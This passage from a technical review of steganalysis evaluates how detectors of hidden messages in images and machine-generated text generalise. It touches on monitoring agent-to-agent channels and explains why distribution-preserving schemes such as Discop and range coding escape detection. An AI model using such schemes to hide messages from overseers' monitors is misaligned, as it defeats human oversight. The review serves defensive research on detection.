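With a limit of 10 points, five sources were enough, and two of them covered 94% of the 243. With a limit of 2 points, 26 were needed. The researchers then trained a neural detector on mixtures of the selected sources and tested it on photographs from Flickr, whose processing they did not know. A detector trained on Flickr images had an error rate of 24%. Training on the mixture selected with an 8-point limit raised the error rate by 10 points. Random selections of the same number of sources raised it by 17 points on average, and a mixture of all 243 sources, with almost six times as many images as the selected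 mixture, raised it by 18.

The advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Mixtures selected with other limits added between 13 and 18 points on Flickr, with no clear pattern, so the best result may be partly luck. On another collection, random selections did better, adding 7 points where the 8-point mixture added 13. Abecidan and colleagues attribute the poor results on that collection partly to starting with noisy, high-ISO pictures. Even a well-chosen set represents only the variety that the monitor thought to include.

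A monitor that has some of the images under investigation can look for a training source that resembles them. Kodovský and colleagues proposed training a separate detector on each source, averaging the numerical features of the new images, and using the detector whose source has the nearest average. In 2020, Giboulot and colleagues proposed training another classifier to recognise each image's source. In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* (2014), Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont dealt with unlabelled mixtures by grouping similar images into "islets", each with its own detectors.

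The average has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the new images contain messages, which the monitor doesn't know. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, therefore compare the directions in which the features of each source vary most, since hiding a message hardly changes them. If θ₁ to θₘ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance between two sources is

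(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θₘ) / m.

The measure is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are all at right angles. The researchers tested this on 1,000 pipelines, using new images, half of which contained messages. Choosing the source with the nearest average left a regret above 5 points for 20% of the pipelines, while choosing by angle did so for only 2%.

Choosing by angle works less well when there are few images from which to measure the angles. With 100 new images, it still left fewer than 5% of pipelines above the 5-point mark, but with ten images it left between 24% and 45% above it. The method also assumes that all the new images went through the same pipeline.

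When no existing source is close enough to the new images, the monitor can build one that imitates them. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2024) presents TADA, which learns to process raw images so that their noise resembles that of the images under investigation. TADA applies a small adjustable filter to raw images and compresses them with the same JPEG settings as the new images. It then removes most of the visible content from both sets and compares what is left, mainly noise. An algorithm adjusts the filter until the noise in the two sets has a similar distribution and similar correlations between neighbouring pixels. The monitor then runs a fresh set of raw images through this filter, hides messages in copies of them, and trains a detector on the result. The monitor doesn't need to know which of the new images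 contain messages.

The researchers tested TADA on photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different make of camera. The table gives the detectors' accuracy when all 500 images available for adaptation were covers, which is close to what happens in practice.

| Training source | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the same user | 92% | 79% | 81% |
| TADA | 74% | 62% | 56% |
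| Closest of eight sources, by angle | 57% | 75% | 51% |
| Mixture of the eight sources | 61% | 70% | 52% |
| Raw images with matching compression only | 54% | 64% | 50% |

TADA recovered about half of the loss for the Sony images but did worse than doing nothing for the Nikon ones. One simple filter can't imitate resizing or strongly non-linear processing. Every method was close to guessing on the Canon images, which the researchers suspect the user had processed in several different ways.

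TADA also assumes that the monitor knows the embedding scheme, because the monitor has to hide the training messages in the same way as the sender. Experiments on the other three remedies also used the same scheme for training and testing. All four therefore address only the top row of the earlier table, and they have not closed the gap even there. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) still describes detectors that often struggle when the distribution changes.

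### What counts as a source of text

Human-written texts from different sources differ most obviously in topic, length and formality. Machine-written cover texts can also differ in the language model, prompt and sampling settings used to generate them. These are the closest equivalent to an image's processing pipeline, because they can change word frequencies throughout a text without changing its subject.

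Topic may matter more to text detectors than a picture's subject does to image detectors. Image detectors rely mostly on noise, which is partly independent of the scene, whereas most text detectors rely on the words themselves. Film reviews contain few examples of how medical terms are normally used, so a detector trained on them may flag an ordinary medical report as suspicious.

A change in text length alone can raise the false alarm rate. The rare-word detector from the weather example wrongly flags just under 0.3% of 100-word texts. With the same 37.5% threshold, it would wrongly flag about 10% of 20-word texts, because the share of rare words varies more by chance in short texts.

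Sampling settings have a similar effect. Temperature, for example, controls how varied a language model's choices are. A program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities of the four weather words unchanged. At 1.5, they become about 0.41, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.14, so the share of rare words rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The detector now flags about 15% of 100-word cover texts, although the model and topic are the same.

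Fixed-length stegotexts stay the same in this example because the scheme uses all four words equally often at any temperature. The detector still catches about 99% of them and loses accuracy only through false alarms. A new image source changes both covers and stego images, but in generated text, cover texts and stegotexts can change independently, especially if people write the cover texts and a model writes the stegotexts.

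Some of the remedies used for images should transfer easily to text. A monitor can train on a mixture of topics and registers, or keep several detectors and choose the one whose training texts are most similar. If the cover texts come from a known model with known settings, the source is simple to imitate because the monitor can generate more of them. Human writing is harder to imitate because it has no equivalent of a raw image that the monitor could process again. A language model could rewrite existing texts in the right style, but the results would contain traces of that model.

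### What "cross-domain" usually means

Papers on text detectors often report "cross-domain" tests, in which researchers usually train a detector on one collection of texts and test it on another, with the same embedding scheme in both. These tests belong in the top right cell of the four-case table. A good result shows that the detector can handle a new kind of cover text, but does not show whether it can recognise a new scheme. It also does not show that the detector is the generic one Bai and colleagues hope for, which would have to handle more than a change of subject area.

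Cross-domain results should also be compared with those of a detector trained on the new domain, because some domains are harder than others. The bidirectional recurrent detector of Yang and colleagues was about 12 points less accurate on tweets than on news at 1 bit per word, even when it was trained and tested on the same kind of text. If a version trained on news lost 16 points when tested on tweets, only about 4 of them would be due to the mismatch. A paper that reports only the accuracy on the old and new collections can therefore make a detector look much less adaptable than it is.

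### Why false alarms matter most

Hidden messages are so rare in real traffic that nearly all of a detector's errors are false alarms. A change in the cover texts therefore does the most harm when it raises the false-alarm rate. Giboulot and colleagues also consider false alarms the more harmful error, because an investigator can accept a missed message more easily than a false accusation.

Suppose the monitor in the temperature example checks a million 100-word messages, of which 100 are stegotexts. At a temperature of 1, it would raise just under 3,000 false alarms and catch about 99 of the stegotexts, so roughly one alarm in 30 would be correct. If the cover texts came from the same model at 1.5, it would raise about 150,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. In a balanced test, accuracy would fall only from about 99% to 92%, and many readers would conclude that the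 detector transfers well.

Because nearly all real messages are covers, a monitor can correct part of this without labelled examples by running the detector on a sample of the new traffic and raising the threshold until the share of flagged texts is acceptable. In the example, requiring 47 rare words instead of 38 would bring the false-alarm rate back to about 0.2%, but the detector would catch only about 76% of the fixed-length stegotexts.

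A single threshold also works badly when a channel carries several kinds of text. Suppose the model generates 90% of the cover texts at a temperature of 1 and 10% at 1.5. With the original threshold, the overall false-alarm rate is below 2%, but about 86% of the false alarms come from the texts generated at 1.5. If the groups were people with different writing styles, most of those wrongly flagged would be people whose writing was poorly represented in the training data.

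## Tests on schemes left out of training

### What a clean test needs

To test whether a detector can handle an unseen embedding scheme, researchers have to train it without that scheme, called the held-out scheme, and then test it on the scheme's stegotexts. Other things can easily change along with the scheme, and each of them can make the detector look better or worse at generalizing than it is.

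Developers have to keep the held-out scheme out of the training examples and out of every decision about the detector. If they choose the training length, prompt wording or threshold that works best on that scheme, it is no longer really unseen. Such choices can change accuracy a lot. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with several prompts to detect arithmetic coding in tweets. Accuracy was 75% with one wording and 50%, no better than guessing, with another.

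The difficulty of the test also depends on which scheme is held out. Training on arithmetic coding and testing on ADG is a fairly easy test because the two leave similar traces. Holding out Huffman coding, which shifts word choice much more, is a harder test. In Butora and Fridrich's image tests, miss rates varied widely between held-out schemes. Researchers should therefore ideally hold out each scheme in turn and report the worst result along with the average.

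The cover texts should come from the same source in training and testing, and one language model should write all the stegotexts, with the same settings and similar opening words. Ideally, that model also writes the cover texts, because a detector can otherwise score well just by recognising machine writing. The texts should also be about the same length. Bai and colleagues' detectors correctly labelled fewer than 80% of texts under 10 tokens, at least 90% of those over 20, and all of those over 70.

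Comparisons between schemes should also match payloads. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FADRW*, trained detectors on posts from Reddit, X and Weibo. On Reddit, their F1 score for arithmetic coding was 90% at 0.24 bits per word, 62% at 4.20 bits and 44% at 4.88 bits. For ADG, it was 12% at 4.13 bits. The gap is therefore 78 points with arithmetic coding at its lowest payload, but 50 points at nearly equal payloads. ADG hides as many bits as the model's probabilities allow, so researchers usually have to adjust the other schemes to match it.

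Some schemes are hard for any detector. Researchers therefore need to compare a detector's result on a held-out scheme with that of a detector of the same design trained on that scheme, as with a new cover source.

Finally, evaluators should fix the false-alarm rate at a low value, using cover texts that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Checking a low rate takes many cover texts. If a detector flags none of n cover texts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A test with 1,000 cover texts therefore can't show that the rate is below 0.3%. Confirming the rate of one in 11,000 from the earlier monitoring example would take about 33,000 cover texts with no false alarms.

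*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) meets part of this standard. It compares clean and message-carrying versions of the same language-model responses, tests on held-out topics, and includes a threshold chosen to flag about 1% of clean responses.

### Training on one scheme and testing on another

A 2024 experiment by Bai and colleagues comes fairly close to a clean test for text. They used Bloomz and Llama, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each that are now several generations old. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained about 4 million additional ones. The detector receives a text and a question about whether it is steganographic, and answers in words.

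Without this training, the two models correctly labelled only 43% to 56% of texts, depending on the collection and scheme. Their general ability to read and judge text was therefore not enough to detect any of the three schemes, even though many stegotexts were clumsy enough to seem odd to a person.

Bai and colleagues trained a detector on one of three embedding schemes (arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and ADG) and tested it on the other two. They also trained it on one of three text collections (film reviews, news and tweets) and tested it on the others. They ran seven older detectors through the same tests. This design can separate the effect of a new scheme from that of a new kind of text.

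The Llama detector transferred well between schemes, with negligible loss of performance between arithmetic coding and ADG. Its performance fell much more when the text collection changed, which Bai and colleagues suspect happened because its training texts lacked variety. The Bloomz detector performed better under some changes of collection. When trained on film reviews with arithmetic coding, it did well on news with the same scheme, unlike the older detectors.

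Tweets were the hardest texts for the detectors to classify. These detectors rely partly on fluency, and ordinary tweets are often fragments of speech, so a sentence that would be suspicious in a film review may be normal on Twitter. Tweets also average about 10 tokens, compared with about 25 for the film reviews, so they give a detector less evidence.

### One detector for many schemes

Bai and colleagues then trained a single Llama detector meant to work on any text. Its training set contained 10,000 film-review sentences with arithmetic coding, 5,000 tweets with Huffman coding, and equal numbers of natural sentences from each collection. They chose film reviews because these were the most varied, and added tweets to improve detection of short texts.

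They tested this general detector on about 1,000 stegotexts for each combination of scheme and collection, and on 1,000 natural texts from each collection. The last column of the table comes from an earlier experiment in the same paper, in which they trained a separate Llama detector on each combination.

| Test texts | Scheme in training? | Stegotexts caught | Cover texts flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy of a dedicated Llama detector |
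|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, arithmetic coding | Yes | 93.5% | 5.3% | 94.10% | 89.35% |
| Film reviews, Huffman coding | On tweets only | 83.9% | 5.3% | 89.30% | 90.95% |
| Film reviews, ADG | No | 89.8% | 5.3% | 92.25% | 89.15% |
| Film reviews, Discop | No | 76.2% | 5.3% | 85.40% | – |
| News, arithmetic coding | On film reviews only | 74.4% | 12.4% | 81.00% | 87.55% |
| News, Huffman coding | On tweets only | 66.9% | 12.4% | 77.25% | 89.95% |
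| News, ADG | No | 75.7% | 12.4% | 81.65% | 88.45% |
| Tweets, arithmetic coding | On film reviews only | 77.0% | 21.7% | 77.65% | 79.30% |
| Tweets, Huffman coding | Yes | 81.8% | 21.7% | 80.05% | 82.35% |
| Tweets, ADG | No | 78.7% | 21.7% | 78.50% | 78.40% |

Only ADG and Discop were completely absent from training. The detector did very well on ADG. On film reviews and tweets, it was at least as accurate as a Llama detector trained on ADG.

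Changing the collection from film reviews to news lowered the share of stegotexts caught by 14 to 19 percentage points, while changing the scheme from arithmetic coding to ADG lowered it by about 4 points on film reviews and had no measurable effect on news. On film reviews, the share was 93.5% with arithmetic coding and 89.8% with ADG. On news, it was 74.4% with arithmetic coding and 75.7% with ADG, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 stegotexts per test. The comparison covers only two schemes, which leave similar traces, so the small effect of changing schemes may not hold for others.

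Huffman coding is a better test of how far the training carried over. It was the easiest scheme for the dedicated Llama detectors to detect in all three collections. The general detector was trained on it only in tweets, where it detected more Huffman stegotexts than any other kind. In film reviews, it detected fewer Huffman stegotexts than ones made with arithmetic coding or ADG, and in news it missed a third of the Huffman stegotexts. LSB matching showed the same pattern in the image experiments.

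A plausible reason is that only Huffman coding made the film-review sentences much more predictable than natural ones. The detector therefore would not have learned to flag predictable text from the film-review part of its training set, which used arithmetic coding. The pattern did not hold in another new collection, Commonsense, where the detector caught 76.2% of the Huffman stegotexts, 71.0% of those made with arithmetic coding and 68.8% of those made with ADG.

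The detector also caught 78.7% of ADG tweets. It might have failed on them if it had learned only from the low perplexity of Huffman tweets, so it must have used other clues, some of which may have come from the film reviews.

The accuracy of 85.40% for Discop, a distribution-preserving scheme, presumably comes from recognising machine-written text, since people wrote the natural sentences.

### How good these results really are

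The false-alarm rates are far too high for monitoring ordinary traffic. The detector flagged 5.3% of natural film-review sentences, 12.4% of news sentences, 21.7% of tweets and 22.5% of the Commonsense texts. At the rate for tweets, a million innocent messages would produce 217,000 false alarms. The detector outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to raise, and Bai and colleagues don't report how many stegotexts it would still catch at a lower false-alarm rate.

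On news, which the general detector had never trained on, nearly all of its shortfall against the dedicated Llama detectors came from missed stegotexts. It caught 67% to 76% of them, while the dedicated detectors caught about 90%. Its false-alarm rate was 12.4%, about the same as the 10% to 14% implied by the dedicated detectors' precision and recall. A detector can therefore miss more stegotexts in a new kind of text without raising many more false alarms.

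The film-review results may be inflated. Bai and colleagues describe a film-review collection of 10,000 natural sentences and 10,000 stegotexts for each scheme, and they say they trained the general detector on 10,000 natural sentences and 10,000 arithmetic-coding stegotexts. Unless they drew the test sentences separately, some of them had already appeared in training. This overlap would help explain why the general detector wrongly flagged only 5.3% of natural film-review sentences, while the dedicated detectors flagged 10% to 13%. A larger training set could also explain the difference. The 89.8% detection rate for ADG is more trustworthy because the training set contained no ADG stegotexts.

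Bai and colleagues also chose the training mix after seeing the results of the transfer test, which included ADG and news, so neither was entirely new to them. They had less opportunity to tune the detector to Discop and the two additional collections, Commonsense and Aclimdb.

The general detector had its best results on Aclimdb, where it reached 94% to 98% accuracy and flagged only 3.3% of natural texts. But the collection's name suggests that it contains film reviews from the IMDb website. If so, its texts are close to the training texts, and the results are little evidence of how the detector would perform on a new subject.

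Bai and colleagues compare the general detector with a "best baseline", an older detector trained on the same combination of text type and embedding scheme. The baseline they list is often not the best one. For film reviews with arithmetic coding, they list an accuracy of 68.17%, but another older detector in the same paper reached 74.40%. They make ten comparisons on film reviews, news and tweets, and all but the one for Discop can be checked against earlier results. In eight of these nine, the listed figure is the accuracy of TS-CSW, which was never the best of the seven detectors. For tweets with ADG, they list 71.80%, which is TS-CSW's accuracy on film reviews; the best older detector scored 67.17% on those tweets.

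Correcting the baselines reduces the general detector's lead on film reviews with arithmetic coding from 26 points to 20. On news with Huffman coding, it puts the general detector 2 points behind an older detector trained for the task. The dedicated Llama detectors are a fairer comparison because they use the same language model as the general detector. The general detector scored 7 to 13 points lower than they did on news and 0 to 2 points lower on tweets.

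### Training on a mixture of schemes

Some papers train a detector on several schemes and then test it on those same schemes together. *STLC-KG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2025) describes such a test as a test of generalization, but both of its schemes, arithmetic coding and ADG, were in the training set.

STLC-KG uses a fine-tuned language model of about 6 billion parameters and ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations between words. It aims to detect the small errors of fact or logic that random message bits can introduce into a text. One example in the paper is a sentence in which Steve Jobs introduces the iPhone 5, which came out after his death. The detector looks up a text's words in ConceptNet, builds a network of related words, and combines information from this network with the language model's representation of the text. It is not obvious how ConceptNet would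 help with the iPhone example, since it covers ordinary words rather than named people and products.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the detector on one scheme at a time in the single-scheme tests. For the mixed test, they combined stegotexts from both schemes under the same label.

| Collection | Arithmetic coding only | ADG only | Both schemes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 76.99% | 76.57% | 70.69% |
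| Film reviews | 84.76% | 83.73% | 74.76% |
| News | 85.68% | 84.49% | 80.09% |

Mixing the schemes lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 points. SSM, an older detector designed for mixtures, lost roughly 4 to 7 points in the same comparison. These drops are odd given the 2024 transfer results. If a detector trained on arithmetic coding works almost as well on ADG, a detector trained on both schemes should perform well on both.

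Part of the loss may come from how the figures were calculated. When a test has equal numbers of cover texts and stegotexts, the accuracy of any detector that beats guessing lies between its precision and its detection rate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe their data as balanced, yet in all six single-scheme results the accuracy is higher than both. If the reported precision and detection rates are correct, the loss from mixing is only about 2 points on tweets, 6 on film reviews and 3 on news.

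The same figures imply that the detector flagged roughly 25% of natural tweets, 23% of film reviews and 18% of news texts in the mixed test. Even with a second scheme in the training set, the detector's false-alarm rate was too high to be usable, including for schemes it had seen.

A mixed test is useful to a monitor who knows which schemes senders are likely to use, because it shows whether a single detector can handle all of them, but it provides no direct evidence about schemes outside the mixture. To test generalization, Wang, Zhou and colleagues would have needed a third scheme that appeared only in testing.

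### "Few-shot" detectors

"Few-shot" can have different meanings in text steganalysis. In *FADRW*, it means that stegotexts make up less than 1% of the training data, not that the detector needs little or no experience of a scheme. The paper covers Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and ADG, and leaves none of them out of training.

When more than 99% of the training texts are covers, a detector can make very few errors by labelling everything a cover. To counter this, Liu and colleagues start with ordinary training and give the stegotexts more weight in later stages. They also adjust the detector's scores so that it has to separate the rare stegotexts from the covers by a wider margin. On Weibo posts with arithmetic coding at 1.17 bits per word, these changes raised F1 from 52% to 62%.

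The new method helped much less with ADG. Ordinary training gave an F1 below 5% on all three platforms, and the new method raised it to 12% on Reddit, 16% on X and 23% on Weibo. A rival training method reached 21% on Reddit and 19% on X, and did about as well as the new method on Weibo. These results are not directly comparable with those of the Llama detectors, which trained on equal numbers of covers and stegotexts. They suggest that a weak trace is very hard to learn from rare examples, even when those examples come from the scheme being tested.

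Elsewhere, "few-shot" means that the detector gets only a few labelled examples of the scheme it must detect. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly labelled between 49% and 70% of texts when given 32 labelled examples in its prompt. It did worst on tweets generated with Huffman coding, which were the easiest tweets for the fine-tuned Llama detectors. ChatGPT evidently did not learn from the examples what made those tweets easy to detect.

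Other researchers have used meta-learning, which trains a detector on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to capture what different stegotexts have in common. They also describe a lifelong-learning detector that learns tasks in chronological order and is designed to retain what it learned from earlier ones. Both approaches could help a monitor detect new schemes as they appear.

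Few-shot adaptation requires correctly labeled stegotexts from the new scheme. A monitor might be able to get them if investigators seize a sender's software or researchers publish the scheme, but not if the monitor doesn't know the scheme exists. A good few-shot result shows how quickly a detector can learn a scheme, but not how many messages it would miss before then.

### How few schemes and texts researchers test

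The survey by Yan and colleagues covers 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, which make 8,880 possible pairs, but individual papers test very few of them. The general detector of 2024 was tested on four schemes, FADRW on three, and STLC-KG on two. The comparison tables in the review by Wang and colleagues also include only two hiding methods, Fang's and RNN-Stega.

Testing on so few schemes can make even the ranking of detectors unreliable. In that review, two detectors tied at 94.3% accuracy on tweets with 1 bit per word under the Huffman version of RNN-Stega. On tweets with the same payload under Fang's method, one scored 85.2% and the other 78.6%, a difference that testing only on RNN-Stega would have missed. In both tests, the detectors were trained on the same scheme they were tested on.

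The cover texts are just as repetitive. Of the 60 detection methods, 46 use the same collection of tweets, 43 the same film reviews and 31 the same news collection, according to Yan and colleagues. The tweets date from 2009 and the film reviews from 2011, and researchers collected both to study whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Yan and colleagues note that these three are still the only widely used benchmarks, although they don't reflect how people write or use language models today.

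Designers of new hiding methods often run detectors on their stegotexts to show how hard they are to detect. The five detectors they use most often all date from 2019 or 2020, so a new scheme can look secure because it defeats detectors that are several years out of date.

Detectors based on large language models might have been tested better. The survey by Yan and colleagues includes five, of which two come from Bai and several of the same colleagues, and a third is STLC-KG. Tang and others (2025) built a detector for strongly concealed stegotexts that can either generate an answer or classify the text directly. They tested it on the same three collections as most earlier work. Barlow (2026) extracts several kinds of features from each text and uses other data.

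No known benchmark leaves one text scheme at a time out of training, although one may exist outside the commonly shared preprints. The survey lists the lack of common benchmarks as an open problem. Papers use different texts, language models, detectors and measures, so even many separate results can't replace a systematic test.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such tests. The general Llama detector took nine hours to train on one graphics card. At that rate, a researcher could train ten detectors, each with a different scheme left out, in less than four days.

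## Detecting machine-written text instead of hidden messages

In many text benchmarks, people wrote the cover texts and a language model wrote the stegotexts, so the label "stegotext" marks both a hidden message and machine writing. A detector that learns only to recognize machine writing will score well on such a benchmark. It will also seem to generalize to new embedding schemes, because switching from arithmetic coding to ADG, for example, changes how the message is hidden but not which model writes the text.

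### One label for two differences

In 2021, Yi and colleagues reported that the probabilities of individual words differed significantly between generated stegotexts and carrier texts, and they designed their pre-training method to exploit this difference. If people wrote the carrier texts, the difference combines the effect of hiding a message with the effect of using a language model to generate the text.

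The usual two labels, cover text and stegotext, which Yan and colleagues also use in their formal definition of the task, include no separate category for machine-written text without a hidden message. Such text should count as cover text. But a detector trained only on human-written covers learns to treat signs of machine writing as evidence of a stegotext.

Yan and Murawaki use an inequality that separates the two effects. Let H be the ordinary text on the channel (human writing, in these benchmarks), M the model's ordinary output, and S the model's output with hidden messages. Then

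d(H, S) ≤ d(H, M) + d(M, S).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference any detector could achieve between the shares of texts it flags from the two sources. Designers of embedding schemes focus on d(M, S), because d(H, M) depends on how well language models imitate people. A benchmark with human-written covers tests d(H, S), which can be large even if hiding the message does not change the distribution of the model's text.

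### The Discop result step by step

The general Llama detector trained by Bai and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy on Discop, a scheme absent from its training. On its face, this is impressive generalization to a very hard scheme. The argument against that reading goes as follows:

1. Discop chooses words so that its stegotexts follow the same distribution as the model's ordinary output.
2. A detector that sees only the text, without the key, must therefore flag Discop stegotexts and ordinary output from the same model equally often, apart from chance.
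3. The detector flagged 761 of 999 Discop stegotexts (76%) and 53 of 1,000 human film-review sentences (5%).
4. It would therefore have flagged about 76% of ordinary sentences from the same model with the same settings.
5. The gap of 71 percentage points thus comes from the difference between human and model writing, and none of it from the hidden message.

Another result in the same paper supports this. An older detector trained on Discop stegotexts and human covers reached 76% accuracy. Discop leaves no trace for a detector to learn, so this detector too must have learned to tell GPT-2 text from human text.

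Much the same probably holds for ADG and arithmetic coding, which do leave a small trace. A result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much that trace can help:

d(M, S) ≤ √( (ln 2 / 2) × KL divergence of the whole text, in bits ).

With GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured an average of 0.00016 bits per token for ADG and 0.00195 for arithmetic coding. The film-review stegotexts in the Llama experiment averaged 28 and 26 tokens for these schemes. At those lengths, hiding the message could create a gap of at most 4 points for ADG and 13 for arithmetic coding, but the detector's actual gaps were 84 and 88 points. Unless Bai and colleagues used versions that distorted word choice far more, the detector was mostly recognising machine-written text, which would explain the nearly lossless transfer between the two schemes.

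A detector that responded only to machine writing should flag ADG and Discop stegotexts equally often, but this one caught 90% of the ADG texts and 76% of the Discop texts. The 14-point difference is much too large to be chance, and ADG's own trace could explain only 4 points of it. Perhaps the Discop texts were generated with different sampling settings or had different lengths. The paper gives average lengths and perplexities for the other three schemes but not for Discop.

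### Other possible explanations

Discop preserves the distribution in theory, but a rounding error or a bug in the implementation could distort it in practice. To account for the whole 71-point gap, such a fault would have to add at least 0.056 bits of KL divergence per token in texts of 26 tokens. That is about 350 times the figure for ADG, and more than the 0.042 bits of Meteor, the most distorting scheme that Yan and Murawaki measured with GPT-2. GPT-2 would also have to write film reviews that no detector could tell from human ones. A fault may well have contributed, but it is hard to believe that it caused most of the gap.

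Programs often truncate the vocabulary by discarding the least likely tokens before choosing the next one. People do use unlikely words, so their absence is an easy clue that text is machine-written. The embedding scheme Discop preserves the distribution it is given, even a truncated one. Ordinary machine output with the same truncation has the same clue, so the clue doesn't help a detector find hidden messages. It would help only on a channel where innocent senders use the full vocabulary and the sender of hidden messages does not.

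Average lengths in the Llama experiment are fairly close, at 23 tokens for natural news sentences and 24 to 26 for news stegotexts, depending on the scheme. The texts can still differ in how their lengths are distributed, and a detector may respond to spacing, punctuation or sentences that break off.

The most serious difficulty for the argument is that a text may break off mid-sentence. Discop preserves the probability of each next word, but a program that stops as soon as the message runs out may produce texts of unusual length or with unfinished endings. These would be real effects of hiding a message, so step 2 would fail. But a sender could easily avoid them by letting the model finish its sentence, so a detector that depended on them would not be very useful.

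### Tests with covers from the same model

The obvious check is to generate the covers with the same model as the stegotexts. Yan and Murawaki did this for their own scheme, rotation range coding, which treats the message as a point on a line, as arithmetic coding does, but shifts the point by a shared pseudo-random amount before each word. They also tested SparSamp, a distribution-preserving scheme from 2025.

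For each of three language models, they generated 5,000 pairs of texts. Each pair contained a stegotext and an ordinary random sample from the model, both with the same number of tokens. The opening contexts were the first ten words of web texts from a public collection. In the main experiments, the models could use their whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1. They fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on 60% of the data and kept 20% for testing. The table shows the accuracy of each detector.

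| Detector | Scheme | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | Range coding | 49.3% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| BERT (base) | SparSamp | 49.9% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| RoBERTa (base) | Range coding | 51.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa (base) | SparSamp | 50.5% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | Range coding | 48.9% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| RoBERTa (large) | SparSamp | 49.2% | 51.8% | 47.6% |

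All 18 results lie within three points of 50%, about what guessing would produce on a test set of one or two thousand texts. Median perplexities with GPT-2 were also similar, at 81 for ordinary samples, 83 for range coding and 84 for SparSamp. Three human judges did no better than the classifiers, with accuracies between 47% and 51%.

The theory predicts this result, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table because it has no positive control. Yan and Murawaki did not run the same detectors on a scheme with a known trace, such as Huffman coding, and a detector that had learned nothing would also score 50%.

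The detectors were trained for 20 passes over the data, with 2,048 texts per update. If the training set had 6,000 texts, each pass contained only three updates, or about 60 in total. Training took around five minutes. This may be enough to learn an obvious difference, but the detectors could easily have missed a faint one. The mathematical proof is therefore a better reason to believe that the scheme leaves no trace than the failure of these particular detectors.

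The comparison with the Discop result is still informative, although the detectors and schemes differ. Even an older detector reached 76% on a distribution-preserving scheme when the covers were written by humans, while three pre-trained detectors stayed at chance on two such schemes when the covers came from the same model as the stego text.

### How detectors of machine-written text generalize

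If a steganalysis classifier mostly recognises machine writing, it should have the same strengths and weaknesses as detectors built for that purpose, which have a mixed record on unfamiliar text.

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) is the most systematic recent test. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts from four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. For each text, seven language models wrote a counterpart on the same topic under each of six prompting strategies, which gave 504,000 machine-written texts. The prompts specified the length of the human text. The researchers also removed features such as an opening "Certainly!", bullet points, section titles and stray symbols, so that a detector couldn't succeed through formatting alone.

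They then fine-tuned two kinds of classifier on every combination of domain, model and prompt, and tested them by changing one of the three at a time.

| What changed between training and testing | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly perfect accuracy |
| Prompting strategy | 80% to 89% when either side used prompts with three human examples; little change for other strategies |
| Language model | Poor transfer from Qwen or Solar models to Llama; more stable between the others |
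| Domain | As low as 57%, from abstracts to news |

A new prompt or language model changes only the machine-written texts, while a new domain also changes the human-written ones. Changing the domain caused the worst losses, as it did for the Llama steganalysis detector. This fits the idea that the Llama detector relied on signs of machine writing, but a new domain could just as well disrupt a detector that relied on real traces of hidden messages.

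To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues also measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tenses and pronouns, and checked whether changes in the gap between human and machine text correlated with changes in accuracy. For new language models, the strongest overall correlation was a moderate 0.42, with past tenses. For new domains, no single feature remained significant after a correction for the number of features tested. A monitor therefore can't use a few features of a new channel to predict how well a detector will work there.

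David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, compared trained classifiers with Binoculars, a 2024 method that needs no training examples, on text from eight OpenAI and Anthropic models released between 2023 and May 2025. Binoculars failed on the newer models. It uses two similar language models and divides how poorly one predicts the text by how poorly it predicts the other's predictions. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

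Trained classifiers still worked well on the models they had learned from, but transfer between generations was uneven and could work in one direction but not the other. David also found that a detector can catch almost nothing at a low false-alarm rate and still do well on a common summary measure, the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one.

He trained the detector further on the hardest cases, meaning human texts that looked machine-written and machine texts that looked human, and then set the threshold with a large pool of human documents. This reduced false alarms from about 1% to about 0.25%, with 90% of machine texts caught. The general Llama detector's false alarm rates were far higher, from 3.3% to 22.5%, although most of its test texts were probably much shorter. He concludes that reliable detection requires continual recalibration for particular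 models rather than a fixed universal detector.

This matters for detecting hidden messages because Bai and colleagues barely varied the generator in their scheme-transfer tests. Every stegotext came from a copy of GPT-2. If a sender used ADG with a different language model, the detector's accuracy could fall sharply even though ADG was in its training set.

### Channels where every message is machine-written

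Recognising machine-written text can help find hidden messages if ordinary senders write everything themselves and a machine-written message is suspicious in itself. It does not help on a channel between language-model agents, where a model writes every message. Dimgba and Williams point out that good performance at separating human from machine text does not show that a detector can distinguish a model's encoded output from its unmodified output.

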